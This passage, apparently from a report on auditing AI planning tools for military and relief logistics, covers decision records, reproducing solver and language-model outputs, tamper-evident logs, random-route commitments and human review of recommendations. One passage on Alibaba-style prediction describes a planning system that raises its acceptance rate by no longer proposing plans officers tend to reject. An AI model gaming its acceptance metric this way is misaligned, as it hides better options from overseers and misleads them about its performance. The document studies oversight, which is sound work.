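The record scored six out of six and the log scored two. But Chernov chose the questions, and the log was bound to do badly on most of them, because admission control receives only one proposal and so has no alternatives to list. The questions are still a useful way for a buyer to test a supplier's logs.

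Chernov took the ranking stored in each of ten records, picked the top option that had passed the policy checks, and got the system's choice every time. This confirms that the system followed its ranking, but not that the ranking was right.

Chernov's design includes a snapshot of conditions at the time of the decision, but the prototype doesn't store one. Its records therefore got full marks without the information an investigator of the flood would want most. None of the six questions covers the age of the data, who approved the plan or what that person saw.

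The prototype also shows that failed checks can be hard to record. Chernov tried to express 49 real-world policies in the prototype's rule language, and at first it could handle only three. Such policies often apply to every item in a list, such as "every truck must weigh less than the bridge's limit." An extended version handled 28, but it still can't count or add, so it can't check a load's total weight against an aircraft's limit or record that the aircraft is overloaded.

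### Recording why a plan has to wait

Chang and Chang's *TRACE* is a standard format for recording the reasoning behind a claim, such as "the North Channel is passable". It is one of three unrelated projects called TRACE, including Ayala-Romero and colleagues' system for writing readable rules. A record in Chang and Chang's format contains the claim, the evidence for it, any tests it failed, the missing information, a way to get that information, and a verdict to accept, qualify, revise, defer or reject the claim.

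The system that uses these records may not make any lasting change, such as clearing a plan, without one. Nobody may edit a stored record, so corrections are added as new versions linked to the old. Software that reads the records must treat an incomplete one as a reason not to act, and must add a note of what it did. Even when the verdict on the evidence is favourable, whoever has the authority must still give permission to act.

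Chang and Chang illustrate this with a flood rescue. Four residents are waiting in an apartment building, and a boat can reach them by a short channel or a longer detour that someone has seen to be open. A prediction model gives the short route a 0.92 chance of success. But the model also reports a score of only 0.28 for how well its data support the forecast, and 0.82 for how unlike its training data the situation is. Four records follow:

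- The claim that the short channel is passable gets "defer". The record names the missing information, a current observation of the channel, and proposes sending a drone. The boat stays put.
- The claim that the drone can inspect the channel and return gets "accept", which clears the drone but not the boat.
- The drone finds debris. A new version of the first record changes "defer" to "reject", and the original forecast stays on file.
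- The claim that the detour will work gets "accept", and the boat leaves once the human commander approves.

Chang and Chang call the example "not an empirical result". They chose the numbers to show how the records work and have not yet run the experiment that would test whether the records improve decisions. The "defer" verdict is still a good idea. With it, the officer in the blood case would have known to ask for a bridge inspection, and an investigator could have seen whether anyone did.

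The third TRACE, from Temel's *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026), records how a warehouse robot chooses its movements. For each decision it stores the sensor readings, the alternatives, and the conditions that would have changed the choice. In one example the robot stopped for a worker 1.5 metres away. The record made at that moment includes the break-even distance of 2 metres, at or beyond which the robot would have slowed down instead of stopping.

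In a simulation of 500 decisions, keeping this record took 0.12 milliseconds and 2 to 5 kilobytes of storage per decision. A robot that makes ten decisions a second would fill up to 4.2 gigabytes a day. A planning office that makes 100 recommendations a day would need about half a megabyte a day, plus its data snapshots, so storage is not a good reason to go without records.

Temel's figures on the quality of the records are less reliable. The paper reports that 98.1 per cent of the records contained the action, the alternatives and the reason, but also that 23 of the 500 did not, which would make the figure 95.4 per cent. Either figure largely reflects failure rates that Temel built into the simulation, such as a 2 per cent chance that the reason would be cut short. Temel compares these results with LIME, SHAP and another method, but estimated their scores from their designs without running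 them. Temel also didn't ask an investigator to reconstruct an incident from the records.

### Rerunning a solver

A solver's result is harder to reproduce than a simple calculation such as 400 × 0.90 = 360. Gurobi says that its solver always gives the same result for the same model and settings on the same computer with the same version of the software, but several common practices break this guarantee.

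A time limit can make a rerun give a different result. A large plan may take hours to solve completely, so planners often stop the search early and use the best plan found so far. How far the search gets depends on what else the computer is doing. In *Same model, same parameters, but different solutions*, a question on Gurobi's support site, a user reports running one model twice with a 30-minute limit. One run produced a plan that scored about 54,080, where lower is better, and the other found no plan at all. The successful run proved only that no plan could score below about 47,190, so a better plan could still beat its plan by up to 12.7 per cent of its score. This maximum possible improvement is called the *optimality gap*.

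Gurobi's *WorkLimit* setting limits the amount of work instead of the time, so the search stops at exactly the same point every time on the same hardware. But a work limit can't guarantee an answer within ten minutes, so an urgent plan may still need a time limit. In that case, the record should include the plan, the optimality gap and the amount of work done. An auditor can then try that amount as the work limit for a rerun.

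A rerun can also return a different load when several loads tie, as the three loads for the relief flight do if a pallet of blankets is worth 5, when each scores 20. Which one the solver returns depends on many small choices during the search. Gurobi's solver makes these choices using pseudorandom numbers, which a formula generates from a starting value called a *seed*, so the same seed leads to the same choices. The order in which a program lists the pallets can also affect the result, and some programs list them differently on each run. The record should include the seed and the model that the solver received, because the code that built the model may build it differently next time. Designers can also add a tie-breaking rule, such as preferring the lightest load.

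Large searches also divide the work among several *threads*, streams of calculation that run at the same time. FICO's solver can coordinate the threads in a fixed order (deterministic mode) or give work to whichever thread is free (opportunistic mode). Opportunistic mode can use the processors more fully, but its results may not be repeatable. An agency could explore options in the faster opportunistic mode, then switch to deterministic mode for any plan that somebody will sign.

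After a few years, the original computer and software version may both be gone, but an auditor can still check the record without them. Simple code can recalculate the recorded plan's score and check that the plan stays within the limits, and any modern solver can then look for a better plan. A different load that also scores 20 isn't a problem, but if the solver finds one that scores 22 within the same limits, either the original search stopped too early or the record is false.

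### Rerunning a language model

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. It calculates how probable every possible next token is, and normally picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. Engineers can fix the seed for these random picks. They can also set the *temperature*, which controls the randomness, to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token.

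*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why neither setting guarantees the same answer. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which its chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can affect the last digits. In the usual computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference that small can change which one the model uses, and the rest of its answer may change too. A planner could therefore get different advice from the same request when more people are using the service.

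*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these variations and found them negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1, but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. If a model has to write either "road" or "aircraft", a rerun is least reliable when the two words have similar probabilities, which is also when an auditor is most likely to want one. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites tests in which a model's accuracy on the same questions varied by double-digit percentages between runs, even at temperature zero.

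Engineers can keep the order of the additions the same whatever the size of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published a way to do this in September 2025, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact repetition is a "tractable engineering problem". However, this method is slower. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a repeatable answer forced the whole batch through the slower method, and the server's output fell by 56 per cent. *LLM-42* proposes a rival method that slows only the requests that need it, so its developers had an interest in showing how slow the other one is. More precise arithmetic also removes most of the differences, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

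An agency that runs a model on its own computers can use any of these remedies, but one that rents a model over the internet usually can't, because the supplier decides how to run the server.

### When to store the answer instead

Some parts of a recommendation can't be rerun. A weather service that issued a forecast at 14:05 today will give a different one tomorrow. A supplier may retire a language model, after which customers can't use it. A contract can require the supplier to keep a working copy for as long as an inquest or lawsuit is possible, preferably with a third party in case the supplier goes out of business. Otherwise, the record has to contain the answer, the exact request, the time, the model version and the settings.

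A stored answer is weaker evidence than a successful rerun, because the auditor has to trust that the software produced it. While the model is still available, the auditor can run it repeatedly to see how often it gives the same answer. A stored "road" is easy to believe if the model recommends the road in 97 runs out of 100. If it does so in only 55, the stored answer may well be genuine, but the risk owner was relying on a recommendation that was almost as likely to come out differently.

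Designers can avoid much of this problem by using the language model only to translate questions into constraints. If the record stores those constraints, an auditor can repeat every later step with a solver.

### Sealing the record

Stored answers are useful only if nobody has changed them. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that logs are ordinary files, which anyone with enough access can rewrite. Intruders often do this to hide what they did, and a planning office might be tempted to do the same after an embarrassing failure.

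A *hash function* makes changes detectable. It turns a file of any length into a short code, and changing even one letter of the file gives a completely different code. In practice nobody can find a second file with the same code. A *hash chain* links each record to the one before:

*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), record *i*)

Here *H* is the hash function and *h*(*i*) is the code for record *i*. Because each code depends on the previous one, changing any record changes every code after it. In this example, somebody changes the officer's reasons after the event. The codes are invented, and real ones are much longer.

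| Record | Original code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recommendation | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. Response and reasons | a40b | 19d3 |
| 3. Outcome | 52f8 | e6a0 |

The chain alone is not enough, because a person who controls the whole database could change record 2 and recalculate all the later codes. Deleting the last record would also leave a shorter chain with nothing visibly wrong. To detect either change, the office has to send the latest code to someone it doesn't control, such as the hospital or an inspector. The code reveals nothing useful about the records, so this is safe even when they are secret. If the inspector holds 52f8 and the chain now ends in e6a0, somebody has tampered with it.

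An office that sends its code only at midnight has nearly ten hours to change its record of what happened at 14:05. It would be better to send a code when the risk owner responds, before anyone can know how the delivery turned out.

A matching code proves that the records haven't changed since the office sent the code, but not that they were true. A chain will preserve a false bridge report, and it can't show that a record is missing because nobody made it. Chang and Chang accept a similar limit in their own system, where the automatic checks "verify field consistency, not field truth".

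### Checking a random route

Planners sometimes want a recommendation to be unpredictable. Lawrence reports that General Reed of US Transportation Command wants to move from "vulnerable, predictable routing" to "randomized push logistics". ("Push" logistics means sending supplies before units ask for them.) Reed's reason is that an adversary can study regular deliveries and use AI to find where an attack would do the most damage.

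Choosing routes at random makes auditing harder. Suppose that software follows Smith's example and chooses route A 50 per cent of the time and routes B and C 25 per cent each. If the convoy takes route C, the record is consistent with the policy, but it would be equally consistent if a planner had picked C to send business to a friend's fuel station. The planner could do this without falsifying anything, by rerunning the draw until C came up. That would take four attempts on average, and ten attempts would produce C at least once 94 per cent of the time.

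Publishing the software isn't enough to let others check its results. Kroll, writing for LSE about computerised lotteries, explains that a program may take its randomness from the time of day or mouse movements, for example. Nobody can recreate those conditions later, so nobody can confirm that a particular draw was honest.

A fixed seed makes the draw repeatable, but an enemy who learned the seed beforehand could calculate the route. The planners have to keep the seed secret until the convoy is safe, then prove that they didn't change it. Kroll and colleagues recommend a *cryptographic commitment*, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The planners give the auditor a code that reveals nothing about the seed but would match no other seed. Ed Felten, one of Kroll's co-authors, had earlier suggested this for airport security. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure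 random checkpoint* (2012) describes his scheme, in which the agency commits to a random value before the checkpoint opens and the public can verify at the end of the day that it chose passengers fairly.

For a convoy, the procedure could work like this:

| Step | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planners | Choose a long random number *R*, and send the auditor *H*(*R*, routes, odds) |
| 2 | Auditor | Sends back another random number, *Q* |
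| 3 | Software | Calculates *H*(*R*, *Q*, convoy number), converts it to a number between 0 and 1, and picks the route |
| 4 | Planners | Reveal *R*, the routes and the odds once the convoy is safe |
| 5 | Auditor | Checks that these match the code from step 1, then repeats step 3 |

With Smith's odds, a result below 0.50 means route A, from 0.50 up to 0.75 means route B, and anything higher means route C. If the auditor calculates 0.62, the software must have chosen B. If the record shows C, either the record is false or somebody changed the route after the draw.

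Without the auditor's number, *Q*, the planners could try different values of *R* in private until one gave the route they wanted, then commit to it. Because they receive *Q* after committing, they can't choose *R* to get a particular route. The auditor can't predict the route either without knowing *R*. *R* has to be long because an enemy who obtained the code from step 1, and who already knew the routes and odds, could test every possible value of a short one. The planners also have to number the convoys before they receive *Q*. Kroll and colleagues warn that an official can manipulate a fair set of random numbers by changing the order in which cases receive them.

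If no auditor is available when *Q* is needed, *Q* could come from a public source. Educated Guesswork describes lotteries and the last digits of share prices as suitable, because anyone can check them and no likely cheat can control them. An enemy can look them up too, so a convoy would still need the secret *R*.

The auditor in this procedure learns the routes, which may be unacceptable if the auditor comes from an ally or a contractor. More advanced cryptography can reveal less to the auditor. Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms* explains how a traveller could confirm that a checkpoint had treated them correctly without learning whether a secret list or chance had selected them. A similar method might let an outsider confirm that a draw was honest without seeing the map.

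A draw that nobody has tampered with can still come from a bad policy, such as one that gives a road with a weak bridge a good chance of being chosen. Planners could also refuse to reveal *R*, in which case the auditor would know that something was wrong but not what it was.

Commanders also need to be able to reject a route, for instance after a landslide, so the record should include both the route drawn and the route taken. Suppose they dislike route C and redraw whenever it comes up. Each rejection may have a sensible reason, but route A's share of the convoys rises from 50 to 67 per cent, which helps anyone waiting there in ambush. An auditor can notice this pattern only by comparing many records.

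## Whether human review catches bad recommendations

An auditor can also compare many records to find out whether reviewers improve the recommendations. Research on supply planners suggests that they change far too many good figures, but sometimes have information that the software lacks.

### Two errors and the acceptance rate

A reviewer can err by accepting a bad recommendation or rejecting a good one. A recommendation is bad if it was unsound on the evidence available at the time. The acceptance rate, the share of all recommendations that people accept, is the easiest figure to collect, but it measures neither error. In this invented example, two planning offices each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are bad.

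| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations accepted | 880 | 810 |
| Good recommendations rejected | 20 | 90 |
| Bad recommendations accepted | 20 | 90 |
| Bad recommendations rejected | 80 | 10 |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 90% |

Office A stops 80 of the 100 bad recommendations. Office B stops 10, which is as many as it would stop by rejecting one recommendation in ten at random.

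A high rate of overrides is just as hard to interpret. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, which draws on a report by Business Insider, describes warehouse managers who repeatedly overrode new AI software for scheduling staff, partly because they feared having too few workers. They may have been protecting their own area's figures, or known that a difficult shift was coming.

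Counting the two errors requires knowing which recommendations were bad. That is often impossible, because when an officer rejects a recommended convoy, nobody finds out whether it would have arrived. Demand forecasts are easier to judge, since the actual demand becomes known whatever the planner did. For other decisions, researchers can follow the software at some randomly chosen sites and human judgment at the rest, then compare the results. It would be unethical for a relief agency to run that experiment on flooded hospitals, so the best evidence comes from shops and warehouses.

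### Planners who adjust forecasts

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, studied four companies based in Britain (a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products) where software forecast demand and staff could change the forecasts. The researchers collected more than 60,000 forecasts, compared them with what customers bought, and sat in on the meetings where managers approved the changes.

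On average, the companies adjusted 75 per cent of their forecasts. At the companies other than the retailer, the adjustments cut the average percentage error by 3.6 points, a small gain for the effort. Large adjustments tended to help, probably because planners need a good reason to defend them. Small adjustments had little effect, and the later *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) reports that they often reduced accuracy.

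The direction of a change mattered even more, as downward changes helped much more than upward ones. More than a third of the upward changes raised forecasts that were already too high. If the three companies had banned upward changes and kept the downward ones, the error would have fallen by over 20 points. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, saying that planners expected too much from promotions and listened to enthusiastic colleagues in sales.

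Banning upward changes would be reckless for blood, because running out does far more harm than having some left over. The retailer's upward changes seemed to double the error, from 32 to 65 per cent, but its planners were often estimating how much stock would prevent shortages rather than how much customers would probably buy, and they called both figures forecasts. Fildes and Goodwin advise forecasting the most likely demand first and adding the safety margin separately, which seems a better rule than a ban. Suppose the likely demand for blood is 230 units, a forecaster quietly raises the figure to 270, and the doctors then add 20 per cent for safety. The result is 324 units, which is more than the aircraft can carry, and nobody has decided that the hospital needs a margin that large.

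Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and also found limited benefit from planners' adjustments. The adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products. There was little sign that planners made good use of information the software lacked, and they seemed instead to respond to irrelevant or uninformative cues.

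### Merchants who know the suppliers

A field experiment at an American car-parts retailer shows more precisely when overrides help. The retailer's software flagged slow-selling products for removal from particular stores, and its merchants overrode more than half of these recommendations. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the company followed the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others for 12 months, across more than 30,000 products.

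In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found that merchants' overrides of the software's recommendations reduced profit by 5.77 per cent overall, but raised it by more than 23 per cent for products new to the market. The software had no sales history for a new part, while the merchants could ask its manufacturer about demand. Manufacturers see that demand long before independent shops do, because dealers handle repairs during a car's warranty period and buy parts directly from them. Merchants told the researchers that they talked to manufacturers all the time. However, most of the stock was older, and the software did better on those parts.

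Some of the same researchers later tested a different kind of intervention. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let merchants at a spare-parts chain change the demand forecast that went into a stocking algorithm. Profit was 4.92 per cent higher than with no human involvement. The study's web appendix covers 17,476 products and 24 merchants, and nearly all of the net gain came from the top-earning 20 per cent of products. The merchants' changes reduced profit on some low-earning products.

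The appendix also explains why a well-informed person can still make a forecast worse. If *ε* is the software's error and *η* is the merchant's change, the spread of the new errors is

Var(*ε* + *η*) = Var(*ε*) + Var(*η*) + 2 Cov(*ε*, *η*)

The merchant's changes add some variance of their own, Var(*η*), so they reduce the total only if the last term is negative and large enough to outweigh it. That requires the changes to offset the software's errors consistently. Here they did, adding about 2,361 to the variance and removing about 4,130. But a change in the right direction can still do harm if it is too large. If a forecast of blood demand is 20 units too low, adding 30 leaves it 10 too high, which is an improvement, while adding 50 leaves it 30 too high, which is worse than the original error.

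The two experiments tested different decisions, so the gap between a loss of 5.77 per cent and a gain of 4.92 per cent doesn't prove that changing an input is better than rejecting an output. Changing inputs is still a promising idea for auditable systems. An officer who doubts the bridge could lower the convoy's figure from 0.90 to 0.70 and have the software compare the plans again. The decision record would then contain a specific claim that an engineer could check, not just a rejection. The officer would still need the power to reject the plan outright, since some objections don't correspond to any input.

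Other research supports the finding about new products. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* reports that managers' judgement appears more valuable where past data are scarce and demand is volatile. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a researcher's summary of work with a large retailer, adds that overrides can do harm when managers face pressure from stakeholders or have the wrong incentives. In a flood, the software has data from few past floods, so local knowledge is valuable, but staff may also be under pressure from a senior commander who has made clear which plan he prefers.

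*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) studied American judges who could overrule an algorithm when setting bail. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. Judges are experienced and accountable, so a risk owner's seniority alone is a poor reason to expect good overrides.

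### Packers who take a bigger box

Some people depart from a recommendation because they can't carry it out. In the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, software tells workers which box to use and how to arrange the items inside. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages. It distinguishes *information deviations*, where the worker knows something the software doesn't and finds a better solution, from *complexity deviations*, where the worker can't or won't follow the instructions exactly. An order with many items or odd shapes may fit the box in theory and still be hard to pack (Miller, 2020, *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*).

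The researchers built an algorithm that predicts which packages will cause trouble and recommends a larger box for them from the start. In a two-week trial in 2018, Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or the new one. The trial involved 757 workers and 782,360 packages, according to Northwestern University's summary. Among the packages that the new algorithm targeted, the rate of switching to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent.

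In a relief operation, the two kinds of deviation would need different corrections, and a record marked only "overridden" wouldn't show which one is needed. If a driver refuses a route because of a landslide, someone should correct the road data. If a crew can't load the pallets in the recommended order before dark, the loading time in the model is wrong.

Alibaba's method is also risky in high-consequence work, because a system that predicts what people will reject can lower its override rate by never proposing it. In packing, this wastes only a little cardboard. But a planning tool that predicts officers will reject flights in rain might stop recommending the aircraft on a night when it is needed, and its acceptance rate would improve. Designers who use such predictions should therefore also record the plan the system ranked best before adjusting for them.

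### Explanations and the cost of checking

In the early studies that seemed to show that explanations help people tell good advice from bad, the AI was much more accurate than the people (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*). In one, people alone identified fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time, people with the AI 75 per cent, and the AI alone 87 per cent. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their score, even if it didn't help them judge the advice.

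Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words or a written argument. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance further. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

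In a pilot study with the beer reviews, explanations increased reliance on wrong advice less when the screen also highlighted evidence for the opposite answer. Overall accuracy was no better than with one-sided highlights, though. Showing the case for the aircraft alongside the case for the convoy may therefore reduce blind acceptance without improving the average decision.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, explain such results as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain by it. In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how often participants followed wrong advice. Explanations did reduce this overreliance in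 some conditions.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, two of Bansal's co-authors, have since argued that explanations help when they make it easier to verify the AI's answer. Anyone can verify a path through a maze by following it. Highlighted words in a beer review show what influenced the AI but don't establish whether the reviewer liked the beer. By this standard, "the convoy is best if its chance of arriving is above 0.735, and the last bridge inspection was six days ago" is a useful explanation, because the officer then knows whom to call to check the recommendation.

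These experiments predate current language models, and their participants had no logistics training and little to lose. A modern model can write a much more fluent justification than a few highlighted words, which probably makes people more likely to agree without good reason. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) provides recent evidence from working planners, though about accuracy and labels rather than explanations. It combines two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer as it replaced a traditional forecasting model with an AI system.

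Planners corrected both systems' errors but made larger corrections to the AI's, apparently because they had expected more of it. As the forecasts improved, planners changed them less. So people don't defer to a system just because it is called AI, and they may reject its good advice after one conspicuous mistake. None of these studies tested military planners, who work under orders and often against an opponent who wants the plan to fail.

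### Ten minutes and a reliable machine

The trade-off between the effort and the benefit of checking helps to explain automation bias. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of finding an error, multiplied by the harm that catching it would prevent, outweighs the time and effort involved. Time pressure makes checking less worthwhile, because minutes spent on the phone to the roads office delay the blood. A run of good recommendations lowers the officer's estimate of the chance of finding an error. If one recommendation in 50 is bad, an officer who checks them all will usually find nothing wrong for weeks, and may lose the habit of checking before the bad one arrives.

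Noticing something odd isn't always enough to catch an error. The Boeing 737's pilots wondered about the number of children and still accepted the load sheet. False alarms lead people to disregard the software's warnings, as when F-35 squadrons flew aircraft that it had marked unfit. Officers in the same office can therefore accept a tool's plans too easily and also dismiss its warnings.

### Four remedies and a fifth

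*Deciding first* means the officer records a judgement before seeing the machine's. This stops the recommendation from shaping the judgement, and any disagreement shows the officer what to check. Preparing a whole plan would use up the ten minutes, but the officer could write down one number, such as the convoy's chance of arriving, before the screen shows 0.90. But people defend what they have written. None of the supply studies above tested this remedy, so its value for a risk owner is unproven.

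*Requiring written reasons* has more support from experts than from experiments. In *Against Your Better Judgment?*, a survey of 149 forecasters with four case studies, Fildes and Goodwin recommend that managers justify their adjustments in writing. They report that 69 per cent of surveyed companies claimed to record reasons, but none of the four they observed did so effectively. The rule can also backfire if it applies only to overrides, because accepting a bad plan is then less work than rejecting it. It would be fairer to ask for one sentence either way. An officer who accepts the convoy could name the assumption most likely to be wrong.

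*Seeded errors* are faults that an organisation plants to see whether reviewers find them. Because the organisation knows which recommendations are bad, it can measure how many the reviewers catch. An office that misses one fault in ten would still catch all of 20 planted faults about 12 per cent of the time, so a perfect score on a short test proves little. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than real ones. They should be used only in exercises, or where a block stops a planted plan from reaching a driver. The field experiments leave open whether planted faults make people more vigilant between tests.

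A second reviewer, like a second AI system, adds little if they make the same mistakes as the first. The two should therefore check separately, and a joint meeting may be a poor substitute. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that managers tended to adjust the forecasts they saw early in a meeting and, as they tired, approve the later ones unchanged. This is an anecdote, but it is a good reason to put the riskiest plan first on the agenda. Such meetings also took about 80 hours of staff time a month at the drug company.

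The fifth and best-supported remedy is to direct people's attention to the decisions they can improve. In the spare-parts trial, the merchants could have left most products to the software and kept nearly all of the gain. The researchers at Walton College who worked with McKinley similarly advise planners to intervene when they know of an event, such as a strike or a storm, that is missing from the system's data. Fildes and colleagues also found that statistically correcting planners' changes for their usual biases improved the forecasts. A planning office could collect enough repeated forecasts to calculate such a correction for fuel or spare parts, but not for flooded hospitals.

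Reviewing only selected recommendations is risky when rare errors can be deadly. A shop loses little if nobody reviews the recommendations for its low-margin products, but in a relief operation, an unreviewed routine recommendation might send insulin in an unrefrigerated truck. The choice of what to review should therefore depend on the possible harm and the quality of the evidence, as well as on where people have improved the average result.

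### Simple screens and the detail underneath

Some research supports the Northern Command staff who asked for a tool that senior leaders can understand at a glance. In two experiments described in *Information use in supply chain forecasting*, forecasters saw the average effect of past promotions, a baseline forecast, and further information in numbers and words. The extra material distracted them from the average, and they misinterpreted it. A risk owner who reads twenty facts about the road may similarly overlook the convoy's usual failure rate.

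*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* reports a field experiment at a fashion company where staff decided how many products to send to each store, using either a model they could interpret or one they couldn't. When staff felt very uncertain, the results contradicted the usual expectation that interpretability helps. People who can follow a model's reasoning may more easily find reasons to reject good advice.

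Reviewers still need access to more than the recommendation "send the convoy". A layered display keeps the first view short and lets them open the supporting details.

| Layer | When the officer sees it | Contents for the blood delivery |
|---|---|---|
| First | Always | Road, for the highest average delivery; chance that nothing arrives, 10% against 2% by air; advice reverses if the convoy's chance is below 0.735; bridge last inspected six days ago |
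| Second | After one tap | Split load and the rule against it; range tested for each input; source and owner of each assumption |
| Third | On request, usually by a specialist or investigator | Full data trace, model versions, solver settings |

Whether the display works depends on the rule for moving items up to the first layer. The software should put there any broken safety limit and any input for which a plausible value would reverse the recommendation. If a supplier chose the items by hand, it could leave out embarrassing ones.

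An agency should also test the display with the people who will use it. It could plant a stale road report in an exercise, give half the officers the layered screen and the other half a plain one, and count how many in each group call the roads office. It should also give both groups some sound plans and count how many they reject, because a screen full of warnings could lead officers to stop good convoys as well as bad ones.

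### Blame without the means to check

A sceptic could say that human review mainly provides someone to punish. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies automation, coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. She compares the person nearest the failure to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the people inside. That person takes the blame, and the technology and its makers escape it. An officer who signs for a convoy after ten minutes with a one-line recommendation fits the description well.

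Armed forces named an officer to accept each risk long before software wrote plans, and without a named person nobody would have a duty to stop a bad plan. But those officers could question the staff who had drawn up the plan. If software replaces the staff and can't answer questions, the officer still has a duty to stop a bad plan but has fewer means of doing so.

In peacetime planning, an officer who can't check a plan is often right to refuse it. On the night of the flood, refusal may leave the hospital without blood, and the officer will answer for that too. Refusal protects the officer only if the organisation accepts "I could not check this" as a valid reason and has a fallback ready, such as an aircraft and crew on standby.

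Better records help, but they can also be used against the officer. Saved screen images can help clear an officer who was never shown the age of the bridge inspection, but they could also help convict one who overlooked it among 80 warnings. A supplier worried about lawsuits has a strong incentive to add those warnings because each one makes the officer easier to blame, even though it also makes the screen harder to use.

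Investigators could separate the officer's failings from the tool's by repeating the decision. They would show the saved screen to ten other officers of similar experience, give them the same ten minutes, mix the case with sound plans, and not tell them what happened to the convoy. If nine of the ten reject the plan, the first officer was probably careless. If nine accept it, replacing that officer would do little to prevent the same mistake when another bridge report is out of date.

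## Secrecy, suppliers, lost connections and workload

Investigators can show the saved screen to ten other officers only if all ten are allowed to see it. In military supply, much of that screen may be secret. Other parts of the record may belong to the supplier, or be stored on a laptop that has been offline for a week. And if there are too many recommendations to read, a complete and open record won't help much. These problems can arise even when the model itself is easy to audit.

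### Inputs the risk owner may not see

Suppose an intelligence report warns of an ambush on the convoy's road. The software lowers its estimate of the convoy's chance of arriving from 0.90 to 0.60 and recommends the aircraft instead. The duty officer isn't cleared to read the report, so the screen shows either an unexplained 0.60 or only "send the aircraft". Planners at US Transportation Command could easily face this problem. Their tools run on the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the software company Palantir. According to Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, the platform combines classified intelligence with flight paths and ship positions in one interface.

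A redacted summary gives the effect of a secret input but not its content. It might read, "A classified report, three hours old, lowers the convoy's chance of success. Without it, the software would recommend the road." The officer then knows that the recommendation depends on one report and can ask a cleared colleague to look at it, but can't judge whether the report is credible or even whether it concerns the right road.

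Such a summary can also reveal more than its author intended. An officer who knows the break-even value can infer that the secret figure is below 0.735. If the software also answers what-if questions, the officer can enter larger convoy loads until the advice changes back to the road, at 490 units, and calculate the secret figure as 294 ÷ 490 = 0.60. Designers can prevent this by blocking what-if questions that depend on a secret input, but this takes away one of the reviewer's best tools.

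Another remedy is a cleared reviewer, who reads everything and tells the risk owner whether the evidence supports the plan. This gets the report examined, but the risk owner still signs on the reviewer's word. Cleared people are also scarce. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that an engineer in the Pentagon waits most of a year for a security clearance. An agency therefore has to choose its reviewers long before the flood.

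The decision record is worth stealing because it lists the stock, routes and departure times in one place. Old records are sensitive too, because a year of routes shows an enemy the planners' habits, even though each route stops being secret when the convoy arrives. Predictable routing is the weakness that General Reed of Transportation Command wants to remove. The US Army has already had trouble controlling access to a system of this kind. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) describes a memo in which the army's chief technology officer called a new battlefield communications system a "black box" and found that the army couldn't control who had access to what. The army says it has since dealt with these faults.

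Storing the parts of a record separately limits the damage from a theft. The office keeps stock levels in one system, routes in a second and approvals in a third, and links them by a record number, so a thief who breaks into one system gets only a fragment. However, an investigator needs permission from three owners, and the deletion of a single part can make replay impossible. The office should have somebody reassemble an old record every few months to check that it can still be done.

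### Records the supplier controls

A supplier can obstruct an audit without acting dishonestly. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon often can't use data from its own operations to train AI because its contracts didn't secure the rights. Toh notes that Palantir owns the Maven Smart System and licenses it to the army. If a licence doesn't cover logs, an investigator may have to ask the supplier for the record of the army's decision.

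A supplier that runs the model on its own computers can change the model between one recommendation and the next. A planning office might test a model in May and still rely on those tests in July, a month after the supplier replaced it.

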